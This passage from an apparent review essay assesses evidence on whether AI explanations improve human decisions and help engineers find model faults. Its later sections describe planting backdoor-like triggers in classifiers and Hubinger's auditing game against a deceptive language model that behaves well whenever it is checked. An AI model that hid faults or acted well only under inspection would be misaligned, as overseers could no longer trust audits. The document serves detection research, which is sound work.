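Being able to predict a model's output is more useful to people who must judge the model before it is in use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the model's coefficients to design their odd apartments. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so they could see that it would overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms. They also had to know that nobody would pay that much for such an apartment.

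## Do explanations improve decisions made with an AI's advice?

Many people who use a model see its advice on a case and then decide the case themselves. An explanation improves these decisions if people who see it with the advice do better than people who see only the advice. A comparison with people who have no help cannot show this, because the advice alone could account for all of the improvement.

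Three experiments with members of the public illustrate the difference. Lai and Tan (*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, 2018) asked people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020) asked participants whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) used several tasks, including classifying beer reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how often the answers were right.

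| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with advice | Person with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 62% | 73% |
| Fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 68% | 74% |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |

Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. People achieved it only on the beer reviews, and they did so without explanations. On the hotel reviews, explanations came with a gain of 11 points, but people would have done better still by copying the model.

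Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Researchers usually report it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that nobody can apply this standard when making a decision. Suppose two loan applicants submit identical applications, a model recommends both, and one later defaults. Accepting the advice then counts as correct for one applicant and as over-reliance for the other. Fok and Weld would ask instead whether the person had reason to expect the model to do better than they would. If someone is right 60 percent of the time and a model 99.999 percent of the time, it is sensible to follow the model even in the rare case when it is wrong.

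### When the model is much better than the person

Lai and Tan recruited 80 people for each condition through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the reviews in the dataset came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers had invented the rest. The model was a simple linear classifier. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw a heat map that marked the ten words with the largest weights.

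The heat map raised people's accuracy from 61.9 to 72.5 percent. Another group saw no heat map but read in one sentence that the model was about 87 percent accurate. That sentence helped at least as much as the heat map, as this group scored 74.6 percent.

People with the heat map followed the model on 78.7 percent of reviews. If they had chosen those reviews at random, their accuracy would have been

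0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 ≈ 0.71

The first product covers right answers they accepted, and the second covers wrong answers they rejected. Their actual score was only about one point higher, so they had little ability to tell good advice from bad. Even a heat map of randomly chosen words made people follow the model more often. Telling people that the model was only 50 percent accurate, no better than a coin flip, also made them follow it more often, but this second effect largely disappeared when the statement added that the model was right "5 out of 10 times".

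When a model is far better than its users, anything that makes them follow it will raise their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In all of them, except possibly an older study of book recommendations, the model alone would have done better than the people it advised.

### When people prefer the less helpful explanation

Buçinca and colleagues compared two ways of explaining a system's answers to a nutrition question about plates of food. One explanation showed four plates that the system classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers simulated the system and made it wrong on a quarter of the plates. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answers, a form of forward simulation. In another, 102 people answered the question themselves, most of them with the system's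 advice.

In the forward simulation task, people predicted 64 percent of the AI's answers correctly with either explanation, and 62 percent preferred the system that showed similar plates. Among the people who made the real decisions, 63 percent preferred the system that showed ingredient lists, and 65 percent trusted it more. Yet when the AI's advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63 percent of the time with similar plates and only 48 percent with ingredient lists. The question had two possible answers, so each of these errors meant accepting the wrong advice. A designer who followed these users' preference would therefore have chosen the explanation with which they accepted more wrong advice.

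The researchers suspect that people have to study a system's explanations to predict what it will do, but can skip them when making a decision. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred the similar plates.

This experiment also produced one of the better results for explanations, with accuracy rising from 68 percent with unexplained advice to 74 percent with explained advice. The reported p-value of 0.02 overstates the evidence because the test treated 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom had unexplained advice. The team reports that a nearly identical repeat gave the same main results.

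### When the person and the model are equally good

Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as an average participant, to give people a real chance of improving on it. Besides beer reviews, they used Amazon book reviews and logic questions like those on the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each condition. On the reviews, participants earned a large bonus only if they got more than 90 percent right. The model got 84 percent right, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it.

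All the advice came with the model's confidence, such as "62.7 percent". People who received this advice did better on all three tasks than people or the model alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. For beer reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most supported the model's answer, and average accuracy was 88 percent with the highlights and 89 percent without them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the highlights' effect, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about half a point, so a useful benefit is unlikely.

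The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted its advice more often in both cases. On book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5 percent when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes without help.

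The researchers tried to fix the problem by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was below its median. People then accepted doubtful advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. A person can suspect that advice is wrong without knowing the right answer. Explanations written by one of the researchers did no better, so the poor quality of automatic highlights cannot fully explain the result.

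Confidence is a hard baseline for explanations to beat because models tend to make more mistakes when their confidence is low, and a number is quick to read. The number has to be accurate, though, and the team had to correct the network's unreliable raw confidence scores before the experiment. Since no group saw advice without confidence, it is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the number. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included advice with neither a confidence score nor an explanation. In a two-choice task with real data, the advice tended to help people, and explanations added no specific benefit.

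### Fraud analysts

The participants in these experiments were not professionals, and experts might make better use of an explanation. Few studies have tested this, and some of those had no group that saw the model's predictions without explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of five anaesthetists who used a model with SHAP explanations to predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. Their AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the model alone, but without that group we can't tell whether the explanations contributed to the improvement.

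*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison with three professional fraud analysts. A model scored every order at a large online retailer for its risk of fraud. It automatically approved low-risk orders and rejected high-risk ones, and analysts reviewed those in between. In the experiment, the analysts first saw only the details of each order, then the details and the model's score, and finally the details, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that had most influenced the score, according to one of three feature-attribution methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

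The analysts were right on 62 percent of orders without the model, 51 percent with its score, and 57 to 60 percent with both the score and an explanation. The score appears to have made their decisions worse, and explanations appear to have recovered part of the loss, but the gain from explanations was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same retailer and the same analysts, but made it more like the analysts' real work. Jesus and colleagues had selected orders so that half were fraudulent, while the new study used the true rate among reviewed orders, about 15 percent. It also let analysts pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they could at work, and used more orders, 500 per condition. In two extra conditions, analysts saw fake explanations that listed either random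 features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

The most important change was in how the researchers measured success. Accuracy treats every mistake as equal, but a retailer loses more from some mistakes than from others. The team therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would cost:

- A genuine order is worth four times its price, because a satisfied customer will probably buy again.
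- Blocking a genuine order costs 0.8 times its price, since some customers pay another way and most come back.
- Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its price, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts.

Suppose two analysts each review the same twenty orders of $100, three of them fraudulent, and each makes three mistakes. Both are 85 percent accurate, but they can lose different amounts of money. The first approves one fraudulent order, losing $300, and blocks two genuine ones, losing $160. That total of $460 is 7 percent of the $6,800 that the 17 genuine orders could bring in. The second approves every order and loses $900, or 13 percent.

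| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Time per order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. The researchers added ten minutes for each order an analyst passed on, and most of the time saved came from analysts passing on fewer orders. Compared with the score alone, none of the explanations significantly improved any measure of correct decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The fake explanations led to about the same results as the real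 ones. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue, so researchers who reported only accuracy might have recommended it.

The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with real explanations. They rated themselves certain of 36 percent of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24 percent with only the score. They gave the fake explanations low ratings, but their decisions hardly changed.

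Several features of the design changed at once, so it is unclear which of them reversed the conclusion about the score. The fraud rate is a plausible cause. Analysts used to approving most orders will miss many frauds in a sample where half the orders are fraudulent, so their accuracy will be close to 50 percent whatever other information they see.

The second study is more realistic but still small. Three analysts at one retailer saw the conditions in the same order, with the explanations last, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the differences. With about 75 frauds in each condition, the study could also have missed a modest effect in either direction. It gives the retailer no reason to add these explanations, but analysts elsewhere might respond differently.

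### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that these failures occur because an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which is rarely enough to establish whether the answer is right.

Their main example is a maze. A model predicts that there is a route to the exit and draws it. Finding the route might take a person several minutes, but checking that the drawn line never crosses a wall takes seconds. Many problems in computer science have solutions that are hard to find but easy to verify.

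Whether an explanation helps depends more on the task than on the explanation's format. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the model answers "Ulm", they can verify the answer from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia. If the model calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check the rest, because the review might end by calling the film terrible.

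If people could recognise every correct recommendation and solved the remaining cases themselves, their accuracy would be

m + (1 − m) × h

where m is the model's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the remaining cases. Fok and Weld use this to show that even a poor model could help. A person who is right 80 percent of the time, with a model that is right 10 percent of the time, would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent. For the beer reviews, the formula gives 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.82 = 97 percent, if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The participants reached 88 or 89 percent, so better checking could in principle have helped them a great deal.

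On this view, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because a route through the maze is just as easy to check if another program drew it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to learn over time where the model fails.

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the model together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed it, and in those three, the model's advice and a confidence score were enough to produce it without an explanation.

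The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the paper describes no independent check. One of the five successes, a study of quiz questions, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies where the model did better alone.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of being right. If so, explanations should reduce over-reliance when a task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. In the main experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with AI advice that was right 80 percent of the time. Half of them also saw the suggested route highlighted, and that route went through a wall when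 the advice was wrong.

On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted significantly less wrong advice. On smaller mazes there was no clear difference, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule one out. Other participants received the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but took far more work to check. These participants accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as much as people with no explanation. In another experiment, raising the reward for each solved maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

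The researchers then made the errors obvious by changing the colour of the route after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted any of the wrong advice, but only 15 people took part in this condition. The researchers could mark the errors because they had created them, whereas a hospital's model would have to detect its own errors before it could mark them. The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but not how many real tasks allow such a check.

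*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose the best match for a document from a model's shortlist, as a stand-in for choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, yet they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. A third group, which did better than both, used a tool that ignored the model and highlighted passages the two documents had in common. This fits Fok and Weld's account, because shared passages are evidence about the match itself. However, the participants were not the scientists who normally choose reviewers.

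Written arguments from language models can be harder to verify than a route through a maze. Fok and Weld's table includes three studies in which people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of written arguments. People with this help did better than either the person or the model alone in the two studies that let them interact with the explanation, but not in the third, which didn't allow interaction. Asking follow-up questions may make an answer easier to check, but three studies with different questions and participants are weak evidence for that.

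Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided most accurately when they had to commit to a preliminary answer first. They then had a reason to examine the advice whenever it differed from their own answer. Similarly, seeing the model's coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting odd apartment prices if they had first estimated the price themselves. Neither result shows that an explanation adds anything to the advice. Deciding first also takes time and effort, which might be acceptable for a diagnosis but not for hundreds of orders a day.

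### Combining the experiments

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of earlier studies to estimate an average effect. They found 393 articles and kept the nine that reported comparable figures. To combine results from different tasks, they expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

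People given AI advice with explanations performed 0.59 standard deviations better than people working alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79) and 0.07 standard deviations better than people given advice without explanations (95 percent interval −0.15 to 0.30). Among people who classified beer reviews alone, the standard deviation was nine percentage points. On that scale, advice with explanations would add about five points to what people achieve alone, and the explanations would account for less than one of those points.

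The smaller figure comes from 11 comparisons with 999 observations. The researchers defined explanation broadly enough to include a display of the model's certainty, which two of the comparisons tested and which Bansal and colleagues treated as the alternative to an explanation. Results also varied so much that the effect in a new study could be anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations could therefore help considerably in one task and do harm in another, even though the average effect is near zero.

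*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the AI's advice improved performance only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias, for example in how they reported their results, tended to find larger gains, so even this small average may be too high.

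Haag also compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and found no significant difference between them. Fok and Weld's account would predict this, because the same kind of highlighting can let a reader verify where Einstein was born but not whether a film review is positive.

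## Do explanations help engineers find faults in a model?

An engineer who finds a fault in a model before release can remove it for everyone, while people who rely on the model's advice encounter its faults one case at a time. Finding faults is the use of explanations that matters most for safety, because test scores may not reveal the worst faults, as happened with the asthma rule. This use is also common. Most of the explanations Bhatt and colleagues found in companies went to engineers looking for faults.

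### Huskies in the snow

In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mislabelled a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the patches that had most influenced each prediction, and answered again. The number who mentioned snow or the background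 rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

LIME evidently made the shortcut obvious to people who knew that classifiers take shortcuts. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without explanations, so a second look at the photographs may account for part of the change. The students also never saw a sound classifier, and they might have lost trust in that one too. Nearly half of them had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, and snow is easy to see and name. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that their patches could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole photograph.

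Two further experiments used the classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It scored 94 percent on held-back messages but only 57 percent on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 89 percent on the messages and 69 percent on the web pages. People recruited online compared explanations from the two classifiers and were good at choosing the one that would do better in the real world, although the other had scored higher on the held-back messages.

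In the second experiment, people with no training in machine learning read explanations from the worse classifier and marked words that it should ignore. After three rounds, which took each chain of participants about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. This is stronger evidence than the husky study because it tested whether people could fix a model, but again no group tried the task without explanations.

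*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a similar measure, the gain in test performance after users correct the model. The gain depends on the test set. The cleaned newsgroup classifier scored lower on the original messages, and a pneumonia model without the asthma rule would probably score lower on patients from the same hospitals.

### What data scientists missed

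Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested popular tools on the people who use them at work. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then built those problems into a task with a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

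Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each explored the data and a model with one of two tools. Six used a generalised additive model, which, like the pneumonia model, adds up one graph per feature. Five used SHAP with a model made of many decision trees. All eleven then answered questions that directed them to each problem, such as a question about how age relates to income. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

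| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed some ages to 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal workers into three groups with different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60 and so on | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
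| Too few cases | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Participants could answer the last two questions largely from general knowledge. They noticed the four faults in the data 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the jump at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

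In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but considered it just as ready for use and were no more likely to express suspicion. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready. Many relied on their experience with similar performance figures, and some invented reasons why the charts made sense. Participants who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. Kaur (2024) later cited several studies in which practitioners and lay people misused or over-trusted such tools.

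The study had no group without a tool, so it doesn't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults. It does show that displaying a fault isn't enough to make people recognize it. Caruana, who led the pneumonia study, also co-wrote this one. The jump at age 38 was as visible on its graph as the asthma rule had been in the pneumonia study, but Caruana's team had known what to look for. Most of the eleven data scientists had never worked with the census data and had no particular reason to doubt what they saw.

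### Faults that heat maps reveal

A tool may help find one kind of fault but not another. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created four kinds of fault in image classifiers and checked whether feature attributions revealed them. To create a false association, they placed every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97 percent of empty backgrounds as the animal that had appeared against them in training, so it had learned the false association.

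They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the classifier's answers and heat maps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. A sound classifier received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods.

| Fault | What the heat maps showed | What the testers did |
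|---|---|---|
| Animals always on the same background | Weight on the background | Gave median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, with wide disagreement |
| Wrong labels on some training images | Almost the same maps as with correct labels | Rejected the classifier because of its answers |
| Random numbers in place of trained parameters | Little change with some methods | Rejected it because of its answers |
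| Images unlike the training data | Often similar maps to those from a suitable model | Rejected it because of its answers |

The third row agrees with the randomisation tests of saliency maps. The heat maps revealed the background fault most clearly, but the testers were least decisive about it. Most of them noticed that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. With the other faults, they could see that the breed was wrong and hardly used the maps.

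Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this may be specific to dogs, which many people can recognise. Testers who could not judge the answers might have relied more on the maps. That would not have helped them much with wrong labels, since the maps barely differed. In an experiment with birds and dogs, the team compared maps of the same training image from a network that had learned its correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. On a scale where 1 means two images look identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

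### Suspected and unsuspected faults

In these experiments the researchers knew where the fault was and could choose images that would show it, which an engineer usually can't do. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images, but the engineer doesn't know this. If she examines heat maps of X-rays without the tag, they cannot highlight it.

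To create such models, the team added a mark to the training images of one class. For the task of estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they put the tag "MGH" on the images of children before puberty. In other versions they used stripes or blurred the background. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they took unmarked images that it did not assign to the marked class, added the mark, and counted how often its answer switched to that class. They classified a model as faulty if its answer switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every mark and class.

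The team compared heat maps on the same similarity scale, on which two random images score close to 0. These are the results for hand X-rays and the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model against normal model, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |

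An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the tag can find it highlighted in the maps (first row). But the maps also highlight the tag when the model ignores it (second row), so they could lead her to reject a sound model. None of the methods worked well with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The third row represents an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag. The paper concludes that the maps give her no reliable warning. This is plausible for guided backpropagation, because the two models' maps look much alike. The gradient figure of 0.37 is harder to interpret, because the paper's rule of thumb treats it as weak similarity. Those maps did differ, but an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare them with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods when the fault is unknown, and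 reaches the more favourable conclusion that some may be effective.

The team also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not ready for use) to 5 (definitely ready). Only some knew that the classifier might rely on irrelevant marks. Besides SmoothGrad heat maps, the researchers tested influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with examples. The table gives the median ratings.

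| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, with warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only people who had TCAV did so with one. These results are slightly better than the failure the paper considers them to be. Without a warning, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. An engineer with such doubts might investigate further, although a rating of 3 would not stop a release. Influence functions made people less favourable to both models, so they did not help people tell the two apart.

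Confirming a suspected fault is therefore much easier than discovering an unknown one, and it is also where engineers need explanations least. An engineer who suspects the tag can repeat the researchers' check by pasting the tag onto other X-rays and counting how many of the model's answers change. This measures the problem directly, without any explanation. Explanations would help most when nobody has thought of the tag, but the evidence that they work in that situation is weak.

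### Interpretations as hypotheses

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveys over 300 works, mostly on methods for explaining the internal parts of neural networks. It describes this research as "largely unproductive", yielding few tools or insights that are useful in the real world, and attributes this partly to how researchers check their results.

Some researchers argue that an interpretation is only a hypothesis. Suppose a researcher generates the picture that activates one neuron most strongly, and it looks like a dog. Calling this a "dog neuron" is still a guess. If the guess is right, the neuron should respond more strongly to photographs with dogs than to photographs without them. If the network also depends on that neuron to recognise dogs, disabling it should make the network worse at recognising them. Either prediction could fail, because many neurons respond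 to several unrelated things, and some are redundant, so removing them changes little. Even a successful test supports the interpretation only for the kind of images the researcher used.

A confirmed hypothesis may still be of no use to anyone. The survey gives three kinds of result that would show a tool's practical value:

- **Finding new failures.** An engineer uses the interpretation to design inputs that the network gets wrong, for instance by predicting that a small picture of a dog in the corner will change its answer.
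- **Editing the network.** The engineer changes particular parts by hand and gets the change in behaviour that the interpretation predicted.
- **Reverse-engineering.** The engineer works out the method by which the network performs a task.

Räuker and colleagues also object to cherry-picking. Many papers present the neuron or small network on which a method worked best. This makes the method look more reliable than it is and favours methods that can explain only simple parts of a network. They want researchers to choose what to explain at random, or let an opponent choose it, and to report how often the method fails. They also say that methods that depend on a dataset can reveal only how the network treats the kind of data in that dataset, which is the difficulty the engineer had with untagged X-rays.

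The survey's verdict is a judgement, not a count of useful tools, and the survey mentions exceptions. Descriptions of single neurons have exposed undesirable biases in networks, and scores of each neuron's importance have helped researchers find neurons to remove to reduce bias. The survey's main scope also excluded LIME, SHAP and other methods that score inputs. Still, the complaint has persisted. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) writes that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action", but this is also an opinion, offered in support of a research agenda.

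### Planted faults

It is hard to test whether a tool can discover unknown faults, because when an engineer finds nothing, the tool may have failed or there may have been nothing to find. Räuker and colleagues recommend a solution from Hubinger's *Automating Auditing* (2021), in which one person deliberately puts a fault into a model and someone else has to find it.

Hubinger took the idea from a team at OpenAI that included Chris Olah, a researcher known for his work on how neural networks function internally. In the team's version, one researcher might alter an image classifier so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without seeing any of the errors.

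Hubinger's version is for language models and has three players. A judge specifies how the model should behave. An attacker modifies the model to break the specification, for example by training it on false facts about capital cities. An auditor can inspect the model's internals but can't see the original model or the data used to change it. The auditor has to describe what is wrong, and the judge scores the description. If the attacker has given the model a political bias and the auditor finds only that it talks about politics too often, the auditor gets a medium-low score.

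Hubinger would let the auditor run the model on any input, at least at first, so that interpretability tools are measured against ordinary testing. If ordinary testing finds every fault, the attacker has to devise subtler ones. He argues that free exploration rewards researchers for understanding some part of a model very well, whereas safety depends on not missing anything important. He worries most about a deceptive model that behaves well in every situation its developers can check.

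The game needs a precise specification because every large model has flaws that no attacker put there, and an auditor may report one of those instead of the planted fault. The judge can allow for this. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker tries to remove all knowledge of a type of language model but removes only its name. The auditor reports that the name is missing and still gets a high score.

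### Twelve faults and nine tools

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler version in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, using an image classifier with 1,000 possible answers. They planted twelve faults, each linking a trigger to a wrong answer, by altering a small share of the training images (one in 3,000 for most faults) and continuing the training. Casper and one other member of the team had also worked on the survey.

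| Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | Smiley face makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Visual style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes it "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that is really in the scene | Fork makes it "cicada" | 31–43% |

The nine tools, seven existing and two new, all work by feature synthesis. In most of them, a computer adjusts an artificial image until the network responds to it strongly with a chosen answer. If the network has learned to answer "cicada" when a photo contains a fork, an image made for "cicada" may contain fork-like shapes. Unlike a heat map, feature synthesis doesn't require a photo of the trigger.

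For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its pictures per fault and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The team had chosen the model's wrong answers at random, so people could not use common sense to work out that forks were paired with cicadas. A score well above 12.5 percent is therefore good evidence that the pictures helped.

No tool enabled people to identify the triggers more than half the time on average. The new tools and the older method they were based on did best. People who saw the pictures from all nine tools did better still, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nothing worked for the visual styles. Pictures generated to activate neurons inside the network helped less than pictures generated directly for the wrong answer, perhaps because several neurons together represent a trigger and many of the neuron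 pictures showed something else.

The task was also much easier than an engineer's. Participants had eight options, and the tools were already set to target the model's wrong answer. An engineer who didn't know which answer was affected would have to examine pictures for all 1,000 possible answers, which at ten per answer is 10,000 pictures.

The team tested 16 feature-attribution methods separately, on images that contained the pasted triggers. They measured how well each heat map matched the trigger's location, and compared the results with those of a simple edge detector. Only occlusion consistently did better than the edge detector. Five others, including LIME, were modestly better on average. An engineer who had such an image might notice a trigger like the smiley face just as well without a heat map.

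### How natural is a planted fault?

A planted trigger resembles many natural faults in that the network has learned to associate some feature with a wrong answer, and an ordinary test set may contain no example of that feature. Casper and colleagues consider the forks and other real objects their most realistic triggers, because image classifiers also learn on their own to associate forks with food.

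In other respects, planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. This way of planting them tends to produce unusually strong associations, and the team chose triggers that the public would recognise. A natural fault may be weaker, depend on several features at once, or have no simple name. Tools that miss a smiley-face trigger are therefore unlikely to be reliable for subtler faults. Casper and colleagues are more cautious because they used only twelve faults and one form of questionnaire, and they say it is unclear how strongly a failure should count against a tool.

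Arbitrary faults can also make a test harder, because people cannot use their expertise to find them. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk knows at once that something is wrong, but knowing about insects would not lead anyone to suspect a fork. The asthma rule was also a fault only because of how the hospital planned to use the model. A test with random triggers cannot measure how well a tool helps someone recognise that kind of problem.

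Casper and colleagues also looked for faults that nobody had planted. One of their new tools searches about 265,000 ordinary image patches for ones that make a network misclassify a picture when pasted into it. It found that a patch showing a cat can make the network label an envelope as a carton, and that one showing young children can make it label a tandem as a tricycle. Räuker and colleagues wanted tools to find new failures like these.

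The team then tried a case closer to road safety. They looked for patches that would make the network mistake clothing, which often appears with people, for vehicles, traffic lights or street signs. Of 1,000 patches, only one worked on at least half of the images. Without a planted fault, nobody can tell whether the tool missed such faults or the network had few of them.

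## Have tools that look inside language models passed the test of usefulness?

Casper and colleagues tested tools that turn an image classifier's faults into pictures. Tools for language models can read a model's internal state directly, or change it while the model is writing. Since 2025, several teams have compared these tools with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods have usually performed better.

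### Reading and changing internal states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation.

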